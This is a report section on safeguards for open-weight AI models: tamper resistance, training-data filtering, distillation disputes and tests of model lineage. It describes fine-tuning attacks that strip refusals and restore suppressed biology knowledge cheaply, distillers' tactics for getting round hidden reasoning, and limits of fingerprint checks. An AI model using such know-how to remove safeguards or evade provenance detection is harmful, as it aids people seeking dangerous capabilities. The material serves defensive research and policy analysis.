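They judge a safeguard's tamper resistance by how much further training it withstands. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines this formally. Let L(θₜ) be the model's average error on a dangerous task after t steps of further training, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. The resistance is

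τ = the smallest t for which the expected value of L(θₜ) is at most ε

where ε is the error rate at which the model counts as competent. A safeguard with a τ of 500 lasts for 500 steps of that particular training method. The same safeguard can have a much lower τ against another method, so a single good result says little about the worst case.

An early and influential attempt was TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They first used an existing method to suppress its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Then they repeatedly simulated attackers who fine-tuned the model for 64 steps, and adjusted the original weights so that the attacks would achieve less. In simplified form, the training minimised

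a · E[S(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

θ stands for the released weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. S is high if the attacked model is confident about dangerous text, and R is high if the released model does badly on ordinary text or processes it differently than before. E is an average over the simulated attacks, and the constants a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness.

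Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to, but short of, what someone would need to make a weapon. Random guessing would score 25%. In biology, the unprotected model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. Across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, mostly of 500 steps, the TAR model's average score rose only to 35.2%, while that of a model protected by an earlier method rose to 64.9%. TAR also resisted the attacks well in chemistry and cybersecurity.

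TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers in 63.9% of tests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The knowledge safeguard also lowered accuracy on a general test that left out the restricted subject, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three versions.

### When the test conditions change

Other researchers soon found that these results were fragile. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and a safeguard called RepNoise, using the models their developers had released. They used only the kinds of attack the developers claimed the safeguards could withstand.

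Random variation between runs could change the outcome. When Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original TAR attacks five times each, the highest biology score for each attack was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's. The original results fell within the range of these repeated runs, so TAR's developers had reported real results but had not seen the worst ones. RepNoise also failed in some repeated runs. Other small changes to the test conditions made both safeguards fail more consistently.

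An early TAR model seemed to be guessing on the standard biology test, but it scored over 45% when the researchers changed the format of the questions. It still had much of the knowledge its developers thought they had suppressed. A later version fixed this problem but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

Qi and colleagues also found more damage to ordinary abilities than the original test had shown. The later TAR model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects. A releaser would have trouble persuading anyone to use such a model when an undamaged one was available.

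Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe safeguards the way manufacturers describe safes. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a specified set of burglary tools for 15 minutes. This is useful to know, even though the safe can still be opened. A developer could likewise specify which kinds of further training a model's safeguards have withstood, and for how long.

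Outside testers often find safeguards less durable than developers report. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often describe safeguards as surviving fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but outside testers have found that the best methods applied after a model's main training withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

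The broadest recent comparison is *TamperBench* (2026), by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues. They tested 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 with added safeguards, against nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the settings that produced the most harmful answers without reducing general ability by more than 10%. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack. The TAR version's highest score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, but its accuracy on a general knowledge test was about 18% even before the attacks, compared with 45% for the ordinary model.

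Hossain and colleagues then applied seven safeguards to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some worked better against a weaker attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. One cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a safeguard may help companies that fine-tune a model for ordinary work, since even harmless training can weaken refusals, but it would not stop someone trying to remove the refusals.

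### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

TAR was an attempt to suppress what a model had already learned. Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns the subject properly.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). An automated filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. In the other version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

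O'Brien and colleagues used the same biology questions as the TAR researchers but removed those that models could answer from clues in the answer choices. Picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set. On the hardest test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

The researchers then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many steps as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests.

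These results are much better than TAR's, particularly on ordinary ability, but the models were weak by the standards of the time. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the biology test. A larger model might learn more from what remains in the data. Casper and colleagues mention that OpenAI's filtering for its open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective, and that developers usually publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain such differences.

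Running ten thousand steps also costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100, assuming the person already has suitable training data and knows how to fine-tune a model. The data may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that they took theirs from a set of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity documents and questions that cost more than $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous data might be even harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

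Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering in models that predict the properties of proteins. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at other tasks, and the gap grew with model size. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. This cost at most about $80 for the largest model and less for smaller ones. Filtering alone may therefore be a poor way to limit biological models, at least where the missing data is easy to get.

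### The newest results

Some researchers now combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training data most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

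They measured how many tokens of medical text it then took for each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did:

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

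The largest model lost little general ability, although it became noticeably worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The growing ratio is encouraging because openly released models are often far larger than these. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the largest model was trained on. It is also far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two figures are not directly comparable because Glarou and Jaggi counted the training needed to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge of a narrower subject.

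*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* argues that a model can lack information on a subject and still learn it quickly. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) finds fundamental limits on safeguards that work by slowing further training, and suggests looking at cryptography and changes to model architecture instead. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes that people can make to released weights.

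### What filtering cannot stop

A model trained without text about a subject can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding a safeguard that disrupted the model's processing of dangerous text helped, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both further training and supplied information.

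This matters more now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little. That is a reasonable answer for a single fact, but less reassuring for a long project in which the model finds, compares and applies many sources. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own fields better than other people, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also search it badly, but they knew of no direct test in large models.

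Filtering also works poorly against behaviour that requires no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works better on facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, than on tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. A releaser could remove most virology papers from the training data, but could hardly remove everything that teaches a model to write a persuasive email and still have a useful language model, so fraud would remain possible.

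### Whether copying weakens the limit

Seed saved from a hybrid crop is less valuable to replant, and multiplying bacteria occasionally produce mutants that escape the limits built into them. Copying a model neither reduces its value nor weakens its safeguards. Someone has to work to remove the safeguards, but once they are gone, the model is just as easy to copy.

| Limit | Effect of copying | How someone or something gets past it | After one success |
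|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid maize | Uniformity and yield fall | A breeder develops a variety that keeps its performance, usually over years | Farmers can multiply the new variety |
| Sterile seed | The copy does not sprout | The switch fails in some seeds, or a breeder removes it | Fertile seed multiplies normally |
| Microbe with a kill switch | Some copies have a broken switch | A mutation is enough | The survivor's descendants lack a working switch |
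| Microbe that needs a synthetic nutrient | Escape is possible but very rare in the best designs | Usually several unlikely mutations | The survivor's descendants can live without the nutrient |
| Model trained to refuse | None | Someone trains or edits the weights | Anyone can copy the changed model |
| Model trained on filtered data | None | Someone supplies the missing information or trains the model on it | Anyone can copy a retrained model |

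Each farmer normally has to get past the limit in hybrid maize separately, because one farmer who accepts a poor second harvest does not improve anyone else's seed. With a model, one person can remove a safeguard and share the result, which spreads the cost over everyone who downloads it. If removal costs $80 and 10,000 people download the modified model, the cost is less than a cent per user. Even if researchers made removal a thousand times more expensive, it would be only $8 per user.

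*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face already has thousands of such copies, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. OpenAI had delayed that model's release for extra safety testing, which included fine-tuning it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become.

How many people want a limit removed may matter as much as how hard it is to remove. Many users want refusals removed for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction, so a hobbyist will nearly always be willing to do it and publish the result. Far fewer people want a model to regain detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, and someone who restored that knowledge for an attack would have good reason to keep the model private. Each new attacker might then have to find the data and repeat the training. Filtering the training data could therefore be more useful in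 practice than the ease of reversing it suggests, as long as nobody publishes a restored copy.

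## Dealing with distilled copies

A distilled copy has none of the original model's weights, so it may lack the safeguards built into those weights, even if nobody tried to remove them. The original's developer also has a weaker legal claim over a distilled copy than over any other kind of derivative.

### Learning from probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

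pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a sentence begins "The patient has a fever and a", and the teacher gives three possible next words scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| rash | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| limp | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

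At T = 1 the teacher rates "cough" about 7.4 times as likely as "limp", and at T = 2 only about 2.7 times.

The teacher's probabilities show whether "rash" or "limp" is the better alternative to "cough", which a student can't learn from the word "cough" alone. Raising the temperature gives the less likely words more influence on the training.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised the method in 2015. The student's training minimises

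L = a · T² · Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − (1 − a) · log q*

The sum measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's, both at temperature T, and is zero when they match. The last term is the student's ordinary error, where q* is the probability it gives the correct token at temperature 1. The constant a balances the two, and T² makes up for the smaller adjustments that a higher temperature produces.

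A student model might start by giving "cough", "rash" and "limp" a probability of one third each. Training on "cough" alone pushes the other two words down equally. Training on the teacher's probabilities at temperature 2 pushes "limp" down about five times as hard as "rash", because the student's probability exceeds the teacher's by 0.15 for "limp" and only 0.03 for "rash".

People now use the word distillation more loosely. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) applies it to training a model on a stronger model's written answers or reasoning, and to using the stronger model to grade the weaker one. Most of this is uncontroversial. As Toner (2026) told the US Senate, major AI companies routinely distil their own best models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

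### Why released weights make it easier

A company that sells access to a model usually returns only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. It can also limit queries, hide the model's reasoning and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can see every probability and all the reasoning, pays only for computing, and has no account that can be suspended.

With full probabilities, the teacher can also score each token of a passage the student generates. Training can then correct the student's own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's writing. But model families often split text into different tokens, so a distiller has to match up the two vocabularies or train on the teacher's text instead.

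A person with the weights could fine-tune them instead of distilling the model. Distillation is more attractive to someone who wants a smaller model, a different architecture, or a way to avoid the terms attached to the original weights.

### What the student inherits

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model shows how much ability a student model can gain from its teacher. The company fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without a teacher.

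Refusals are less certain to pass on. A student learns them from the teacher only if the training examples include them, and a distiller who collects answers about programming may have none. A distiller can also delete any that turn up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, but it gives no measurements. Sokhansanj wants a US government institute to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them.

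Missing knowledge is different. A teacher that never learned about dangerous viruses cannot teach the subject, although the distiller can add material from elsewhere.

A student model can also pick up traits that appear nowhere in the text it trains on, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned students on the rest. Some of these students then named cats as their favourite animal.

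Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In that case, a small training step on almost any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the student can acquire unrelated traits as a result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested two different models, Qwen and OLMo, with each as teacher to the other, on preferences for three animals. The student's preference never rose by more than 1.3 percentage points, and in several cases it fell.

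Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even within one model. When tested with the same standing instruction used in training, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9%. The effect also depended on the adapter's rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

In October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found instead that traits could pass between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. Part of the disagreement may be because some of its student models trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which carry far more information than a list of numbers. If so, hidden traits may pass more easily from open-weight models, since anyone can obtain their full probabilities.

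Cleaning the text may not remove such a trait. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have seen traits survive faithful paraphrasing. But the effect is too unreliable for a releaser to pass on a safeguard this way.

### Who owns the answers

A developer probably does not own its model's answers. Sokhansanj points out that the human-authorship rule in US copyright also applies to these answers, which the developer did not write. Courts more willing to recognise copyright in AI output may give it to the user. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture and gave it to the person who wrote the prompts. By that reasoning, distillers might own the answers they collect.

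Trade secret law is also a poor fit, because anyone with an account can get similar answers from the model. Sokhansanj considers *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a US appeals court allowed a claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a website, but that case involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code. A developer would have a better claim if distillers had obtained hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but Sokhansanj sees no evidence that they did. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes the law as unsettled. The argument hardly applies to a released model, because the releaser has made its reasoning and token probabilities public.

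The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may cover some distillers of closed models. Since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act. Using false identities to regain access after a ban could be enough, and an appeals court has upheld convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public website. A person running downloaded weights does not need access to the releaser's computers.

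That leaves contract, which binds only the person who made the queries. Suppose someone queries a model, breaks a promise not to train competing models on its answers, and publishes the answers as a dataset. A company that trains on the dataset isn't bound by that promise, because it never made it. A licence that counts distilled models as derivatives has the same weakness.

The closest case to distillation in plant breeding is a breeder who studies a rival's variety in the field, then breeds unrelated plants until they have the same height, yield and ripening date. The right over essentially derived varieties covers only plants descended from the protected variety, so it does not cover these. A patent on one gene would probably not cover them either if the trait came from another gene.

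A plant breeder needs years to copy a plant by observing it, though. A distiller gets millions of detailed examples from the original model and may finish in weeks, so this gap in the law matters more to model developers than to seed companies.

### The accusations of 2026

Almost all publicly documented cases of unwanted distillation involve closed models. Their developers can search query logs for suspicious patterns, while a developer that releases weights has no logs of what people do with the downloaded copies.

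In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, account metadata and other clues, but its statement does not include the records that outsiders would need to check this.

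Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

The next dispute concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that within a week a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. The official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

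China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said that the US had no evidence, and that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. The second argument is weak if companies can redirect their queries within a day, as Anthropic described. The ministry also said that many US companies distil Chinese models. Those companies may well have permission, since DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation.

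On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a longer list of accusations in a joint advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and repeated the claim that Moonshot used Fable data for Kimi K3.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 that year, so the dates may be wrong rather than the accusation. The agencies also say the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

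Moonshot's list includes one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can distil it without a fraudulent account, because OpenAI published the weights under Apache 2.0.

### How much distillation contributes

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows how central it is. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two companies did, yet its models are among China's strongest. He suggests that DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been closer to ordinary industry practice. Elon Musk has testified that his company, xAI, partly distilled OpenAI's models.

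The number of exchanges does not show how much a distilled model gained from them. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to improve the Qwen student model greatly, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could be useful. Anthropic could also count only queries to its own models. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which supports sanctions, accepts that outsiders have trouble measuring the gain.

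Some newer evidence suggests that distillation matters. In November an unnamed source said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But that is one person's account, and the same week Z.AI released another model, which it said could match models about three to four times its size because of a new design.

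### The US government's response

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in April of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. Sokhansanj notes that Kratsios has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

The main bill is U.S. House bill H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It would authorise sanctions, but its stated purpose is to protect "closed-source, American-owned" models, so it offers little to developers who release open weights. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to the bill tracker The Lobby (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that it would cost $35 million through 2031.

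The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. It will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. A separate bipartisan proposal from October would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

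Just Security proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and moving to financial sanctions if they continue. Hansen was still calling for such listings in November. The US put Z.AI on the list in January 2025, but for allegedly helping China's military, and the company has continued to release models. Just Security adds that other companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

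Lawsuits have played little part in dealing with distilled copies. Anthropic's February account of its response covers detection, information sharing and tighter access, but no legal action. Sokhansanj mentions one recent suit over prompts designed to extract protected information from a model, but it settled before a court ruled on the merits. Prosecutors could bring charges over fraudulent accounts, but Just Security expects indictments against people in China to be hard to enforce.

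### The charge of inconsistency

US developers trained their models on other people's writing and defend this as fair use. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) applies the charge of inconsistency to the US government too. On 1 September, the Justice Department supported OpenAI in its dispute with the *New York Times* and other publishers, calling OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". About a week later, the three agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs.

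Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, and that publishers can sue American developers in US courts. It adds that the government has a security interest in keeping advanced abilities from China's military, regardless of how American companies obtained their training data.

This is a good reason to act against fraud, and perhaps against particular companies, but a poor one for giving developers a right over what others learn from their models' answers. Authors own copyright in the books and articles that developers use, whereas developers probably have no rights in the answers. The reply also does not apply to someone who distils a model from freely published weights, because that person has deceived nobody.

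### Making answers harder to learn from

A developer can also try to make its model's answers less useful for training, for example by showing users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Distillers can respond by asking the model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, which Anthropic says DeepSeek did.

The three agencies recommend altering the answers given to suspected distillers. SecureWorld lists shallower reasoning, different routes to a correct answer and changes of style, all made without telling the account holder. Identifying the right accounts is difficult. Suppose a company has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector flags 95% of distillers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why.

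Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies to every answer, so the developer does not have to identify distillers. It changes how the model chooses each token. The developer uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate how much each possible token would harm a model that trained on it. In simplified form, the teacher then chooses token i with a probability proportional to

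pᵢ · exp(λdᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength. In mathematics tests, student models learned less from these answers than from ordinary ones when teacher accuracy was similar. But a higher λ also makes the teacher less accurate, and each token requires two extra runs of the stand-in model.

None of these methods works once the weights are public, because the person running the model controls how it chooses tokens and can see its original probabilities. A lasting defence would have to be in the weights. In 2021 Ma and colleagues trained image classifiers, which they called "nasty teachers", to rank the right answer first but give misleading probabilities for the rest. The classifiers stayed nearly as accurate, but student models trained to imitate them did much worse. Other researchers later found ways to recover much of the students' lost accuracy.

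This approach works less well for language models. People usually want only a classifier's top answer, but a language model often picks its next word at random according to the probabilities. If the teacher in the fever example swapped its scores for "rash" and "limp", it would mislead students, but it would also write "limp" 24% of the time instead of 9%. A distiller could avoid the altered scores by training only on the teacher's first choices, or could fine-tune the released weights to correct the probabilities before distillation.

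## Proving that one model came from another

Before a releaser can enforce its terms against someone else's model, it must show that the model is a derivative. The other developer may have left out the parent model's name or claimed to have trained the model from scratch. This problem was easier for seed companies.

### Testing a soybean

The simplest test is to spray part of a field with glyphosate. Ordinary soybeans die within a few weeks, and plants with the tolerance gene survive. For a quicker answer, an inspector can crush a leaf or bean in water and dip in a paper strip carrying antibodies that bind to the tolerant enzyme. If the enzyme is present, a coloured line appears within minutes. A strip costs a few dollars.

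A laboratory can also test for the gene's DNA, which often survives processing that destroys the enzyme. Some DNA tests detect the point where the inserted gene joins the soybean's own DNA. All descendants of the same engineered plant share that junction, while a rival's separate insertion would almost certainly be at a different point.

These tests work as well on the tenth generation as on the first, because a crop cannot keep this kind of tolerance without the gene. They do not show how the gene reached the field, and pollen or spilled seed could have carried it there. Unlike these crops, models have no single part that every derivative must keep, so the right test depends on the kind of derivative and on what the investigator can examine.

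### Comparing weights

Anyone who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Independently trained models have unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same data, because training starts from random numbers. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's trained weights and usually stays close to them.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases a lineage test on this difference. The test uses a layer's hidden units, small components that each respond to some pattern in the input. Each layer of the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 11,008 of them. Their order is arbitrary, because rearranging them along with their connections would not change what the model does. There is therefore no particular reason for the fifth unit in one model to resemble the fifth unit in an independently trained one.

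The test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in one with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the greatest overall similarity.
3. Measure how closely the pairs follow the original order.
4. Calculate a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this closely, and combine the results from all the layers.

The measure in the third step is a rank correlation:

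ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is how many places apart the two units in pair i are. ρ is 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart, and close to 0 for independent models.

Five units can be ordered in 120 ways, so independent models would match perfectly once in 120 times, a p-value of about 0.008. With 11,008 units, even a correlation of ρ = 0.1 has a p-value below 10⁻²⁵.

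Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, including Llama 2 and Llemma, which had received 750 billion tokens of training on top of Llama 2's. Unrelated pairs had unremarkable values such as 0.25 and 0.64. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly treated them as independent.

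An investigator can set the test's false-alarm rate by choosing a cut-off. At a cut-off of one in a million, the test should wrongly flag one in a million pairs of independent models, if the developers used ordinary training methods.

Comparing the models' outputs would have been misleading here. Code Llama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but its outputs were less similar to Llama 2's than those of the first Llama, which Meta had trained separately.

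The exact p-value is unreliable when someone has disguised the weights. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test for disguised models and for models with different architectures. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. For related pairs, the results were close to zero, even when the researchers had retrained single layers from scratch.

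A match shows that two models share weights or an ancestor, but not which came first. Both could be fine-tunes of a third model, so the claimant also needs evidence such as release dates or training records. A distilled copy counts as independent of its teacher, so the small models DeepSeek distilled from R1 should match the Qwen and Llama models they started from, but not R1.

Newer tools make such comparisons quicker. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes one that checks a 7-billion-weight model against 37 well-known models in about two minutes, without downloading the whole file. In the main test, it found the right parent for all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. That is too few comparisons to show that false alarms are very rare, because even if the true rate were 2.8%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

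The tool can also estimate the recipe for a merge. It samples weights from the same positions in the merged model (y) and its possible parents (x₁, x₂ and so on), then finds the proportions that fit best:

y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

The proportions must add up to 1. The maker of Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the investigator has to list the possible parents, and an incomplete list can produce misleading proportions.

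Other recent results are mostly positive. In tests on small networks and the old language model GPT-2, Thakur and Khoury's *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from independent and distilled models without error. It also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to Llama 2. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), however, reports that two weight-based measures fell clearly for some fine-tuned models.

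### Comparing answers

A company that offers a model only through an app or website does not reveal its weights, so outsiders can test only its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of control models that are not its ancestors. They count how often each model's next token matches the suspect's. They conclude that the suspect is a derivative only if the possible parent matches it significantly more often than every control model does.

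Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 900. The gap of 10 percentage points is about eight times the typical random variation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though similar training data could still explain it.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of derivatives, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, nearly all the reported matches were correct.

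These figures depend on the collection of models. In the larger of the two collections, 383 of 531 models were derivatives, so even a match reported at random would probably have been right. The choice of control models also matters. With only four control models chosen at random from that collection, fewer than 10% of reported matches were correct. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more mistakes, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models.

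*Stemma* (2026) describes a later method that also needs only text from the suspect model. Both methods assume that the suspect's owner has not tried to evade them.

Identifying a distilled copy's teacher from the copy's answers is harder, partly because investigators need control models that did not learn from the same teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that companies may already have distilled most leading models from one another. Its method compares a student with the same model before distillation, so investigators have to know which model the student started from.

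### Fingerprints planted before release

A releaser can make later proof easier by planting a fingerprint. Before publishing the weights, it trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. The releaser can then try the prompt on a suspect model without access to its weights. If the model gives the same answer, coincidence is unlikely.

One matching answer is rarely enough proof, because an unmarked model can give the secret answer by chance. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) checked 14 unmarked models and found that the probability of this was well below 10% for most of them. If it were exactly 10% for each prompt, and the prompts were independent, an unmarked model would give at least five of ten secret answers about once in 600 tries, and at least eight about once in 2.7 million. Requiring eight reduces false alarms but misses derivatives that have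 lost some of their fingerprints.

How well fingerprints last depends heavily on how the releaser plants them. *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning completely erased one older kind of fingerprint and made another unreliable, while its own kind survived much better. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two datasets. Each paper tested its own design, so independent tests may be less favourable, as they were for tamper-resistant safeguards.

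Unlike a weight comparison, a fingerprint can show which model came first, but only if the releaser can prove when it added the fingerprint. Otherwise someone could add a fingerprint to a copy and claim to have made the original. Depositing a dated record with a third party would help. The releaser also needs spare prompts for testing the fingerprint, because revealing one in a public dispute makes it less useful in the next.

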